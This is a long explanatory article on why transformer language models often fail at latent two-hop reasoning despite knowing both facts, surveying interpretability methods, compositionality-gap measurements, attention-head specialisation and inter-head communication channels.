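# Why transformers with specialised attention heads still fail at multi-step reasoning

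## What a two-hop question asks of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It predicts what comes next in a text, and training on very large amounts of text stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A capable model continues "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon, and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono. Yet models often fail on combined prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", even when they get both halves right. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the same song as its example.

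Researchers call the combined prompt a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining two facts. John Lennon, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity, and the prompt never names him. A model that answers immediately has to identify the bridge entity during a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through all the network's layers to produce the next piece of text. This is called latent reasoning, as opposed to reasoning the model writes out.

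Anyone who hopes to oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning needs to know how much reasoning the systems can do without writing it down, which is what motivated Balesni and colleagues. The subject also matters for correcting what models know. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if a model memorises the answers to combined questions instead of deriving them, editing one fact will not change the answers that depend on it.

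### The parts of the network

The network first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, each vector has 4,096 entries. Each position in the text keeps its own running vector, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Layers only add to this vector. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs, then the MLP adds its own, and the sum goes on to the next layer. What an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers, unless other additions cancel it or are large enough to obscure it.

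Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query *q* and a key *k* is their dot product divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, *q·k*/√*d*. Softmax turns these matches into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes, so a head can read from the right word and still write nothing useful. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and some heads in such models appear specialised, though that term needs defining.

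The MLP, the feed-forward part of each layer, processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function and maps the result back to the original size. Much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the MLPs. They work roughly like a lookup table. When the incoming vector carries both "John Lennon" and "spouse", certain units become active and add a vector that favours "Yoko Ono". After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

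Layers run once per forward pass, in a fixed order. Nothing that layer 20 produces can reach layer 10 of the same pass.

### The example, from first layer to last

Two positions matter most in the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They are the song title, where the description of Lennon ends, and the final word "is", where the model has to produce its answer.

A successful run might begin in the early layers, where heads at the song title copy the relation from "performer", so that the vector there holds both the song and the relation to look up. MLPs at the same position would respond to the pair by adding "John Lennon", completing the first hop. Later, a head at "is" would copy Lennon from the song title, while another head would copy "spouse" from the start of the prompt. With Lennon and "spouse" now in one vector, an MLP in a still later layer would add "Yoko Ono", and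 the remaining layers would strengthen this until it outscores every other continuation.

Whether the network can chain the two facts depends on the order of the layers that store them. Balesni and colleagues give a hypothetical case where the first fact is in layer 20 and the second is in layer 10. The network identifies Lennon only after the layer that could have supplied his spouse has already run. They add that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and more often if the network stores some facts more than once. In that case, bad order alone would leave two-hop accuracy at around 50% or better.

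### How researchers look inside

Several tools recur throughout this literature, and they differ in whether they show that information is present or that the network uses it.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the network's internal vectors (its activations). If a probe can pick out "John Lennon" from the vector at the song title in layer 12, that vector contains the information, but this doesn't show that any later layer uses it.

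Vocabulary projection, usually known as the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the network's final output step to a vector from a middle layer, as though the network ended there, and produces a ranking of all tokens. A high rank for "John" suggests that the vector represents the bridge entity. A low rank is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the method can only detect information that already has roughly the form of an output.

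Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. If the right answer disappears, the network depended on that component in some way. If the answer stays the same, another component may have made up for the loss.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run or another location in the model. For example, one could run the prompt with "Heartbreak Hotel" in place of "Imagine", copy the vector at the song title into the "Imagine" run, and see whether the answer changes from Yoko Ono to Priscilla Presley. If it does, that vector contains the information later layers use to produce the answer, though it may encode the song as well as the singer. One of many variants, back-patching, copies a later layer's activation into an earlier layer of the same prompt.

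Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Suppose the final position, "is", cannot attend to the song title from layer 15 upwards, and the model still gives the same answer. Then any information from the title that the answer depended on reached the final position before layer 15 or through other positions.

### Whether real models take this route

Yang and colleagues made the first large attempt to find the two hops in ordinary pretrained models. They built 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts from Wikidata, covering 52 kinds of combination such as "mother of song's singer", and ran them through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

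To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the description (the song title in the running example) and recorded the log probability of the first token of the bridge's name. They then swapped the song for one by somebody else, or swapped the relation, and counted how often the original wording gave that token a higher log probability. Chance is 50%. The best layer reached 71% in the smallest model and 78% in the largest when the song was swapped, and 63% and 76% when the relation was swapped.

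The second-hop test is more indirect. It compares the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt with those for the plain one-hop prompt, such as "The spouse of John Lennon is". The consistency score is the negative average of the cross-entropies in both directions, so it rises as the two outputs become more similar. Yang and colleagues shifted the internal vector slightly in the direction that most increases the bridge's score and checked whether consistency also rose. It did in at best 64% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, 65% for the 13-billion and 61% for the 70-billion, against 50% by chance, so the second hop, unlike the first, did not improve with model size.

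In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases with the song swapped and 38% with the relation swapped, compared with 25% expected by chance. The 46% figure is weak evidence of a connected route, because two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed in about 45% of cases. The variation between kinds of question is better evidence. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 kinds passed a much stricter threshold of 64% for both hops together.

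The measures have clear limits. "John Lennon" shares its first token with many other names, and the consistency score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. The paper also examines one layer at a time and describes its figures as a possible lower bound.

Later work found this route in only some successful runs. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) examined questions that Llama 3 3B answered correctly. When the model gave the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the opposite appeared clearly in the logit lens before the Spanish word did, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. Across tasks, how strongly the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related to accuracy (*r*² = 0.22). A second decoding method and a causal intervention gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the logit lens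 simply missed the intermediate answer.

The order of events also doesn't always match the walk-through. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes, a method that decodes an internal vector into words by inserting it into a different prompt. For two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B got right, the bridge first became readable at the subject (the song title, in the example) around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the last position around layer 10, which fits the walk-through. For four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last position around layer 4, before the first bridge became readable at the subject, around layer 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall a broad spread of related facts and later attention layers select among them. The hop-by-hop account is best taken as a reasonable sketch of some two-hop successes, but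 it describes longer chains poorly.

### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model answers wrongly, counting only those for which it answers both single questions correctly. A fact the model never learned therefore doesn't count as a failure to combine facts.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 20 two-hop chains. The model answered every first-hop and second-hop question correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. On a second phrasing of the combined questions, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. With so few questions, the size of the gap is only a rough estimate. A typical error was to stop at the bridge, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

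Larger samples give similar results for models of that generation. Liu and colleagues looked at two-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B had each individual fact right. The model answered 609 correctly and 420 incorrectly, a failure rate of 41%. The rate was 59% at both three and four hops.

Larger models tend to have a smaller gap, up to a point. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 39% for the 405-billion one, but found no improvement between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are averages over four tasks, one of them arithmetic. The prompts contained ten worked examples but did not state the relations in words, which probably makes the task harder than an ordinary question.

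In the most recent measurement, *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues switched off written reasoning in 15 open models and asked questions that chain one to six Wikidata facts. They kept only chains whose facts the model could each state separately, and excluded those with an obvious shortcut, such as a direct Wikidata link between the first and third entities. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, which puts the gap at 36% to 63%. With four or more hops, none of the three got more than 12% right.

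In the same study, when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. The models can evidently chain two facts, but they have trouble at two hops when they must recall the facts from their weights. They can also fail when the prompt contains everything they need. Given a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of links, the same models could almost always name a neighbour of a given node, but they named a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

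The 36% to 63% range is probably not a fixed property of transformers, since those are open models and the best closed ones probably do better. In informal trials on two dozen hand-written questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed able to sometimes handle four or five hops without writing out its reasoning, compared with two or three for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Average accuracy also hides how much a model's success depends on the content of the question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 2024 models, excluding questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The best models could combine facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models do worst with facts from artificial training sets. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge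 Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), which describes 100,000 synthetic people, even a model that could name someone's friend and give that friend's birthday rarely answered the combined question for people in the held-out group.

### Why writing the steps out helps

If the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name becomes part of the text. On the next forward pass, it enters at the first layer like any other word, which leaves an ordinary one-hop question. It no longer matters which layer holds which fact, or whether the internal version of "John Lennon" was usable. Researchers call writing out intermediate steps in this way chain of thought.

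Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". To help the models learn to combine such facts, the training set also included two-hop answers for 450 of the 693 invented couples, with and without written steps. For the remaining 243 couples, the models recalled the single facts and did well on two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but scored no better than chance without them.

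Latent reasoning is sometimes possible. Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without written steps when only the first fact was invented and the second was real, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the creator of that language. It could not have memorised those answers, because the people were invented for the experiment.

Written reasoning does not always close the gap. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the gap was 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, but it was still 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents, often in different languages, that together held the answer. In up to 18% of the wrong answers, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly. This figure is a share of errors,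 so it can't be compared with the gaps above. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly in these cases. Supplying the sub-questions raised the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from about 7% to 40%, so some of the difficulty lies in splitting up the question.

### Five candidate causes

The puzzle is why a network that can produce each fact, and that has attention heads able to carry information from one place to another, so often fails to join two facts in a single pass. One common observation, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) draws from earlier studies of model internals, is that the bridge often does appear inside the network and the higher layers then make no use of it. That narrows the search without settling it. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and more than one may hold in the same model:

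- Heads pass information to one another poorly, so that what one head writes about Lennon barely affects what the next head reads.
- The bridge arrives too late, after the layers that hold the fact about Lennon's spouse have already run.
- The bridge arrives in time but in a form that suits producing the word "Lennon" as an answer and does not work as the starting point for a second lookup.
- Attention does not adapt to the combined question, and the heads go on reading from the places that would serve a simpler one.
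- Other heads and learned shortcuts, such as a direct association between "Imagine" and some other famous name, outweigh the correct route in the final score.

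## What it means for a head to be specialised

Most of these explanations assume that particular heads perform specific subtasks, such as fetching the bridge entity or copying the final answer. Researchers call a head specialised when one kind of subtask is associated with its attention pattern, the information readable from its output, or the effect of removing it. A head can have one of these properties without the others.

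The clearest case is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. In "H 1 C 4 M 7 C", an induction head at the second C attends to the 4 that came after the first C and raises the score for 4. Researchers can easily check what it reads and what it writes. It is much harder to say in advance what a head should do with "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", so they have to infer its role from measurements.

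### Four ways to measure specialisation

The simplest measure of specialisation is the attention pattern. Researchers run a model on many texts and give a head a label, such as "previous-token head", if enough of its attention weight falls in one kind of place. Heads can attend by position, as this one does, or by content. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied such labels to Pythia, a family of small open models, and compared them with the components the models used to copy text from different frequency bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were among the core components shared across the bands, so in this case the pattern was a good guide to function.

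Attention patterns can also differ for no useful reason. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) mathematically analysed a single attention layer that has to find one informative token among noise. With little data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the heads differed because they fitted accidents of the training sample rather than distinct features of the data. Heads tracked real features only when the amount of data exceeded a threshold. The layer is far simpler than a language model, but the result is a good reason not to infer that a head has a useful role from a distinctive pattern alone.

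Even an accurate label describes only where a head reads, and only on the texts someone examined. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic for investigating heads, similar in idea to earlier tools that show how other units respond across the full range of data.

Probes test the head's output instead, for instance by using it to predict whether the prompt asks for addition or subtraction. Even when a probe succeeds, most other heads may hold the same information. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected heads whose removal damaged tasks such as arithmetic or comparing dates. A probe could tell from these heads' outputs which task a prompt belonged to, with 76% to 93% accuracy. Probes on randomly chosen heads from the same layers did equally well or better.

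Ablation shows whether the network needs a head, but not what the head does. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, Quirke found a head whose removal lowered accuracy on arithmetic by about 9 percentage points. Removing it also lowered accuracy on other tasks by as much as 10 points, mostly on questions about clock times, so the arithmetic result alone does not show that the head specialises in arithmetic. Removing a head can also improve performance if the head was promoting wrong answers.

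Restoration is a form of activation patching. After removing a head or changing the prompt, the researcher puts back the output that the head produced in an undisturbed run. This restores any information the output held about the prompt's names, numbers and format all at once, so if the correct answer returns, the researcher can't tell which part mattered. Patching can also change the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

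### Specialised heads in multi-step tasks

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that deal with the bridge and heads that deal with the final answer. They tested GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 36 layers and 720 heads, on 100 two-hop questions. A typical question asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, so the bridge is Portugal. A matching version replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, which changes both the bridge and the answer.

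For each head, Zhao and colleagues ran the Messi version, inserted the head's output from the Santos run, and measured how far the model moved back towards the Santos answer. If *m* is the score of the Santos answer minus the score of the Messi answer, the head's effect is

(*m* with the head restored − *m* in the Messi run) / (*m* in the Santos run − *m* in the Messi run).

An effect of 1 means this head alone recovers the whole difference, and 0 means it recovers nothing. Zhao and colleagues calculated each head's effect on the bridge and on the final answer. Only 54 heads had an effect of at least 0.01 on either. Of these, 14 were bridge-dominant, meaning they had more than twice as much effect on the bridge as on the final answer, and 9 were final-dominant, meaning the reverse. The remaining 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for bridge-dominant heads and 31 for final-dominant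 ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016).

A two-hop route would need this order. However, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the bridge using only the first-hop question, which asks for Santos's country. A bridge-dominant head therefore helps the model output "Portugal" when Portugal is the answer. It may or may not help when Portugal is an unstated step towards another answer. The large shared group is also ambiguous, because a head that merely copies information about Santos forward would help with both questions.

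The same study gives some separate evidence that the components it mapped matter. Zhao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large altered facts by training only the heads and MLPs in the mapped circuit (the set of connections that most affects the answer), then asked multi-hop questions that depended on those facts. The model answered 68% correctly, compared with 39% when they trained the whole network, 26% when they trained only the MLPs, and 15% when they trained an equal number of random connections. Choosing the right parts evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the 14 bridge-dominant heads.

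Ma, Wang and colleagues searched for heads with broader functions (*Cognitive Mirrors*, 2025). Their dataset, CogQA, contains 570 questions that GPT-4o split into 3,402 subquestions, which human annotators then checked. Each subquestion has one of eight labels, including retrieval from the text, recall of stored knowledge, calculation and inference. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of all the heads while a model answered, then ranked the heads by their contribution to the prediction. They call the top-ranked heads cognitive heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with high scores ranged from 3.4% for inference to 6.5% for retrieval, and results were similar in five other models.

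With its retrieval heads suppressed, Llama 3.1 8B gave essentially the same answer as before to only 8% of retrieval questions, compared with 85% when an equal number of random heads were suppressed. For knowledge recall, the figures were 38% and 84%. The paper calls this measure accuracy, but the measure compares the new output with the model's original output, whether or not the original was right.

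The heads were less specific than their labels suggest. Suppressing the retrieval heads changed 67% of Llama's recall answers, so by this measure the retrieval heads mattered at least as much for recall as the recall heads did. The recall heads did stand out on another measure of similarity, and the separation was clearer in Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B, suppressing the calculation heads changed fewer calculation answers than suppressing random heads.

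Ma and colleagues also measured correctness directly on 100 school mathematics problems. Suppressing the calculation heads cut the score from 82% to 38% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 94% to 34% in Qwen3 8B. These drops are large, but the reported comparison is with the intact model, not with suppressing random heads. Strengthening the same heads raised Llama's score by only two points and left Qwen's unchanged.

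CogQA provides little evidence about latent reasoning, however, because the models answered one subquestion at a time, with the earlier subquestions and answers in the prompt. Each result therefore reached the next step through the text. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the retrieval heads throughout a chain, the later calculation, inference and decision steps all failed. The earlier wrong answers could explain those failures even without a direct link between retrieval heads and reasoning heads. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that one head may serve several functions, although they label each head as if it had only one.

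The third study, *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), addresses the puzzle more directly because its models had useful heads and still failed. Its benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall, combines facts in the prompt with facts in memory. Given "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", the model has to find Mary's dog and then recall that a dog is an animal. Harder versions also require knowledge to find the right person, such as by calling Frida Kahlo "the artist", and some add a negation. Ni and colleagues built 384 such tasks and tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, and every model whose results they broke down by difficulty scored below 40% on the hardest tasks.

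In yes-or-no versions of the tasks, the model answers whether a claim follows from the prompt. Vicuna-33B, an open model from the Llama family, had two heads that became active when the claim was true and two that became active when it was false. A head counts as active when it puts substantial attention on something other than the first token, where idle heads tend to put it. A small classifier using only the activity of these four heads could separate true from false statements with 87% accuracy on a standard set of sentence pairs, compared with 97% for Vicuna-33B itself.

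To test whether the models use these heads, Ni and colleagues switched on the true heads and switched off the false heads when the right answer was yes, and did the reverse when it was no. Average accuracy on three tasks rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. The heads therefore influence the answer. But the researchers used the correct answers to choose which heads to switch on, so the gain doesn't show that the models could set them correctly by themselves.

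In a further experiment, Ni and colleagues studied several groups of heads in Vicuna-33B that have to bring the relevant item to the end of the prompt. These heads put less weight on the right word in the hardest tasks than in the easiest, with gaps of 38% to 84% depending on the group. Forcing them to attend to the right words raised accuracy close to that of Llama 3 70B, and above it on negated tasks. Borrowing the best-matching attention weights from elsewhere in the same model also raised accuracy, though by less, which means that some other head was often attending to the right words when the heads that needed to were not.

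### Testing whether a role carries over to another prompt

If a head really carries an instruction such as "add", its output should still have that effect in another prompt. Quirke made this the last of four conditions:

1. Necessity: removing the head damages one task more than it damages the others.
2. Decodability: a probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. Same-prompt repair: after removal, restoring the head's original output undoes the damage.
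4. Cross-prompt transfer: moving the output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original operation there.

The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case of specialisation, because removing the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored where the model produced its answer, so this head affects the answer mainly while the model is processing the question.

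The transfer test uses pairs of prompts such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" and "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?". If the head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from the "after" prompt into the "before" prompt should push the model's answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. In such pairs, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, making it roughly 3.4 times as likely. Taken alone, this increase would suggest that the head carries the instruction to add.

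In the control, both prompts required the same operation, so there was no new operation to carry over. The log probability of the source prompt's answer still rose by 1.338, a roughly 3.8-fold increase in probability. Other candidates, including impossible answers, rose too, so the head was evidently carrying general information about the source prompt. This is not very surprising, because the head is in the first layer, where its input contains little beyond the tokens themselves.

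Other heads that passed the repair test failed to transfer in different ways:

| Model and task | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in log probability of the source answer | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose by 1.338 |
| Llama, digit properties | 1.00 | +0.001 | No real effect |
| Llama, comparison | 0.95 | −0.21 | Wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 | No real effect |

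Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test, and none of them transferred an operation cleanly. This is good evidence that the usual measurements can point to the same head without establishing what it does. It is weaker evidence that no head carries an operation, because only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full set of controls, with 25 items per task, and most of the tasks take a single step.

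The transfer test may also have been unable to detect such a head. Quirke took a vector known to carry a task and added it to a prompt that didn't specify the task, which raised success from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. A subtraction prompt asks for the opposite of addition, so a head could carry "add" and still fail to override the prompt. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a state that could be moved in this way.

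Quirke's one extension to multi-step problems also gave a negative result. In problems of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, a probe easily identified from Qwen's residual stream whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. But adding the corresponding direction to the stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 11%, which rules out a large effect at the layer tested. One of the two directions barely affected the model, so its failure is weaker evidence. The experiment also intervened on the residual stream rather than on the output of a head.

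### Whether a head is the right unit

These measurements assign roles to single heads or small groups, but nothing in the architecture forces a computation to fit inside one head. The network adds the outputs of all the heads in a layer. If the total contribution in some direction has to be 2, one head can supply all of it, two heads can supply 1 each, or one can supply 3 while another subtracts 1. The sum is the same, but removing a single head would have a different effect in each case.

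*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examined this possibility in transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several independent hidden factors generated each sequence, so the correct computation was known in advance. The networks represented each factor in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, but they did not always give each factor its own head. Some heads specialised in one factor, while others shared the work on a single factor or contributed to several at once. The arrangement depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training. A head could look meaningless on its own even when the heads together carried out exactly the predicted computation.

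A language model trained on ordinary text shows something similar. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model into many simple pieces. They looked for pieces of which only a few matter for any given input, so that the rest could be removed without changing the output, even if an adversary chose which ones. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, and many had a recognisable function. Even attending to the previous token, one of the simplest roles that researchers assign to heads, involved more than one head. The model has only 67 million parameters, so it is uncertain how far this holds in the models that answer two-hop questions.

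Other evidence suggests that heads are still a useful level to study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the components that several models use for different tasks. MLPs made up the vast majority of the components that two tasks shared, while heads appeared mainly among those specific to one task, at least in larger circuits. Heads seem to account for much of what differs between tasks, even if a single head is often too small, or too mixed, to have its own function. Lists of important components also depend on how researchers search for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Zhao and colleagues' search method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as an alternative to reproduce a model's behaviour comparably well.

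The original puzzle therefore has two possible explanations. The network may have the specialised parts it needs but fail to combine them. The best support for this is that accuracy rose when Ni and colleagues made existing heads attend to the right words. Alternatively, researchers may have read too much into the heads' roles, and a "bridge head" may only pass on information about the song, or help produce "John Lennon" when that is the final answer. One way to test these explanations is to strengthen the connection between a head that writes the bridge and a head that reads it. This should turn some wrong answers into right ones if the parts work but connect badly, but it should do little if researchers have misread the roles, because the network never had that connection.

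## Weak transfer of information between heads

The first of the five explanations is that multi-step reasoning can fail when one head barely reads what an earlier head has written, even if each head works correctly on its own. In the running example, information about Lennon may be present at the song title, but the head that should carry it to "is" picks up very little of it.

### How one head's output reaches another

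*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that one head writes to and a later head reads from. A head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, which has hundreds or thousands, so it can easily write in directions that a particular later head doesn't read.

The residual stream also has limited room. An MLP layer usually has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP units that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP units free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

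The first head's output can enter the second in three ways:

- In query composition, it changes what the second head looks for. A head that has brought "spouse" to the final "is" could make a later head there look for a person.
- In key composition, it changes which positions the second head finds. A head could mark the song title as a place where a performer's name is available.
- In value composition, it becomes part of what the second head copies, such as the information about Lennon that has to move from the title to "is".

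Induction heads depend on key composition. In "H 1 C 4 M 7 C", an earlier head writes at the 4 that the previous token was C. The induction head's key at the 4 contains this information, and its query at the last C matches positions that follow a C, so it attends to the 4. If the earlier head writes this information too weakly, the induction head cannot find the 4, even if it copies well.

### How much the direction matters

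Suppose the first head writes a signal of length 4 at one position, and the second head scores each position by how far its vector extends along one direction. If the cosine of the angle between the signal and that direction is 0.9, the score is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. With nine other positions scoring 0, softmax gives the right position a weight of *e*^3.6 / (*e*^3.6 + 9), or about 80%. If the cosine is only 0.2, the score is 0.8 and the weight falls to about 20%, so most of what the second head copies comes from the wrong positions.

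The signal is equally strong in both cases, and a probe could find it equally well because a probe learns which direction to read. A stronger signal can make up for poor alignment. At a cosine of 0.2, a signal of length 18 would get the same 80% weight. Researchers who insert a strong signal may therefore get a head to respond to information it would normally give very little weight.

### Measuring connections from the weights

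Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score that estimates how strongly two heads connect, using only their weights. They combine each head's four matrices into two: *W*_QK, the product of the query and key matrices, and *W*_OV, the product of the output and value matrices. For value composition from head 1 to head 2, the score is

‖*W*_OV(2) *W*_OV(1)‖ / (‖*W*_OV(2)‖ ‖*W*_OV(1)‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Key composition uses *W*_QK(2) in place of *W*_OV(2), and query composition uses its transpose. The score is zero if head 2 reads none of the directions that head 1 writes. Even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

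They tested the score on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The scores linked one first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous token, to the second layer's induction heads through keys. A software bug caused an error in their original diagram of the scores, and they later published a corrected one.

The score works less well in full language models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier research had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

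Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, explain that the score puts extra weight on the few directions that the matrices amplify most, and that it changes substantially under routine simplifications of the weights. Their alternative ignores amplification and measures only the overlap between the directions one head can write and those another can read. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, which gives a number from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 Small. This measure recovered known query connections more clearly. But of the 20 strongest value connections, the kind that would carry Lennon to "is", only one joined two heads with recognised roles.

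A score based only on weights also leaves out the prompt, so it can show that a connection is possible but not that the model uses it. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of the model that span several heads, which suggests that scoring heads in pairs may miss information that several heads carry together. They have not yet studied how these pieces interact across layers.

### Narrow channels and long lists

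Merullo and colleagues got clearer results by using singular value decomposition to split each head into simpler parts. This technique expresses a matrix as a sum of components that each read along one direction and write along another. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such components.

They applied this to a well-studied task in which the model completes "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head detects that "John" appears twice. Its output reaches several inhibition heads, which make a later "mover" head attend less to "John", so it copies "Mary".

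Most of this communication used very few components. In one inhibition head, the component most strongly connected to the mover head scored five standard deviations above the average for that inhibition head's components. Deleting the best-connected component of a single inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. Merullo and colleagues found channels of one or two dimensions for query and value composition, but not for key composition.

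The inhibition channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the channel's direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second, whatever the names were. When they copied the channel's contents between matched prompts, the difference in score between the two names shrank by 97.5%, but the predicted name switched in only 35% of cases. The channel is evidently a large part of the mechanism, but probably not all of it.

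The same channel is also a bottleneck in a task that Merullo and colleagues call Laundry List. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. GPT-2 Small gets worse as the list grows. To find out why, Merullo and colleagues set three of the inhibition components to thousands of combinations of strengths and recorded which object the mover head attended to. With few objects, each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of strengths. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

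Setting the components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%, so the channel had room for the right signal, but the model had often failed to send it. With eight objects, accuracy reached only about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four, so the channel's narrowness seems to be part of the problem in that case.

Of the work on channels, the study by Merullo and colleagues comes closest to showing a failure of transfer between heads. But they used the correct answer to choose the setting, as Ni and colleagues did when switching heads on and off, so the gains show only what the channel could carry. The task also differs from a two-hop question, because every object is in the prompt and the model doesn't need to recall any facts.

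### Later work on channels

The method in *Talking Heads* could not compute query and key scores for many newer models, because those models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) solves this by moving the rotation into the token vectors, so that a single matrix again describes each head's attention.

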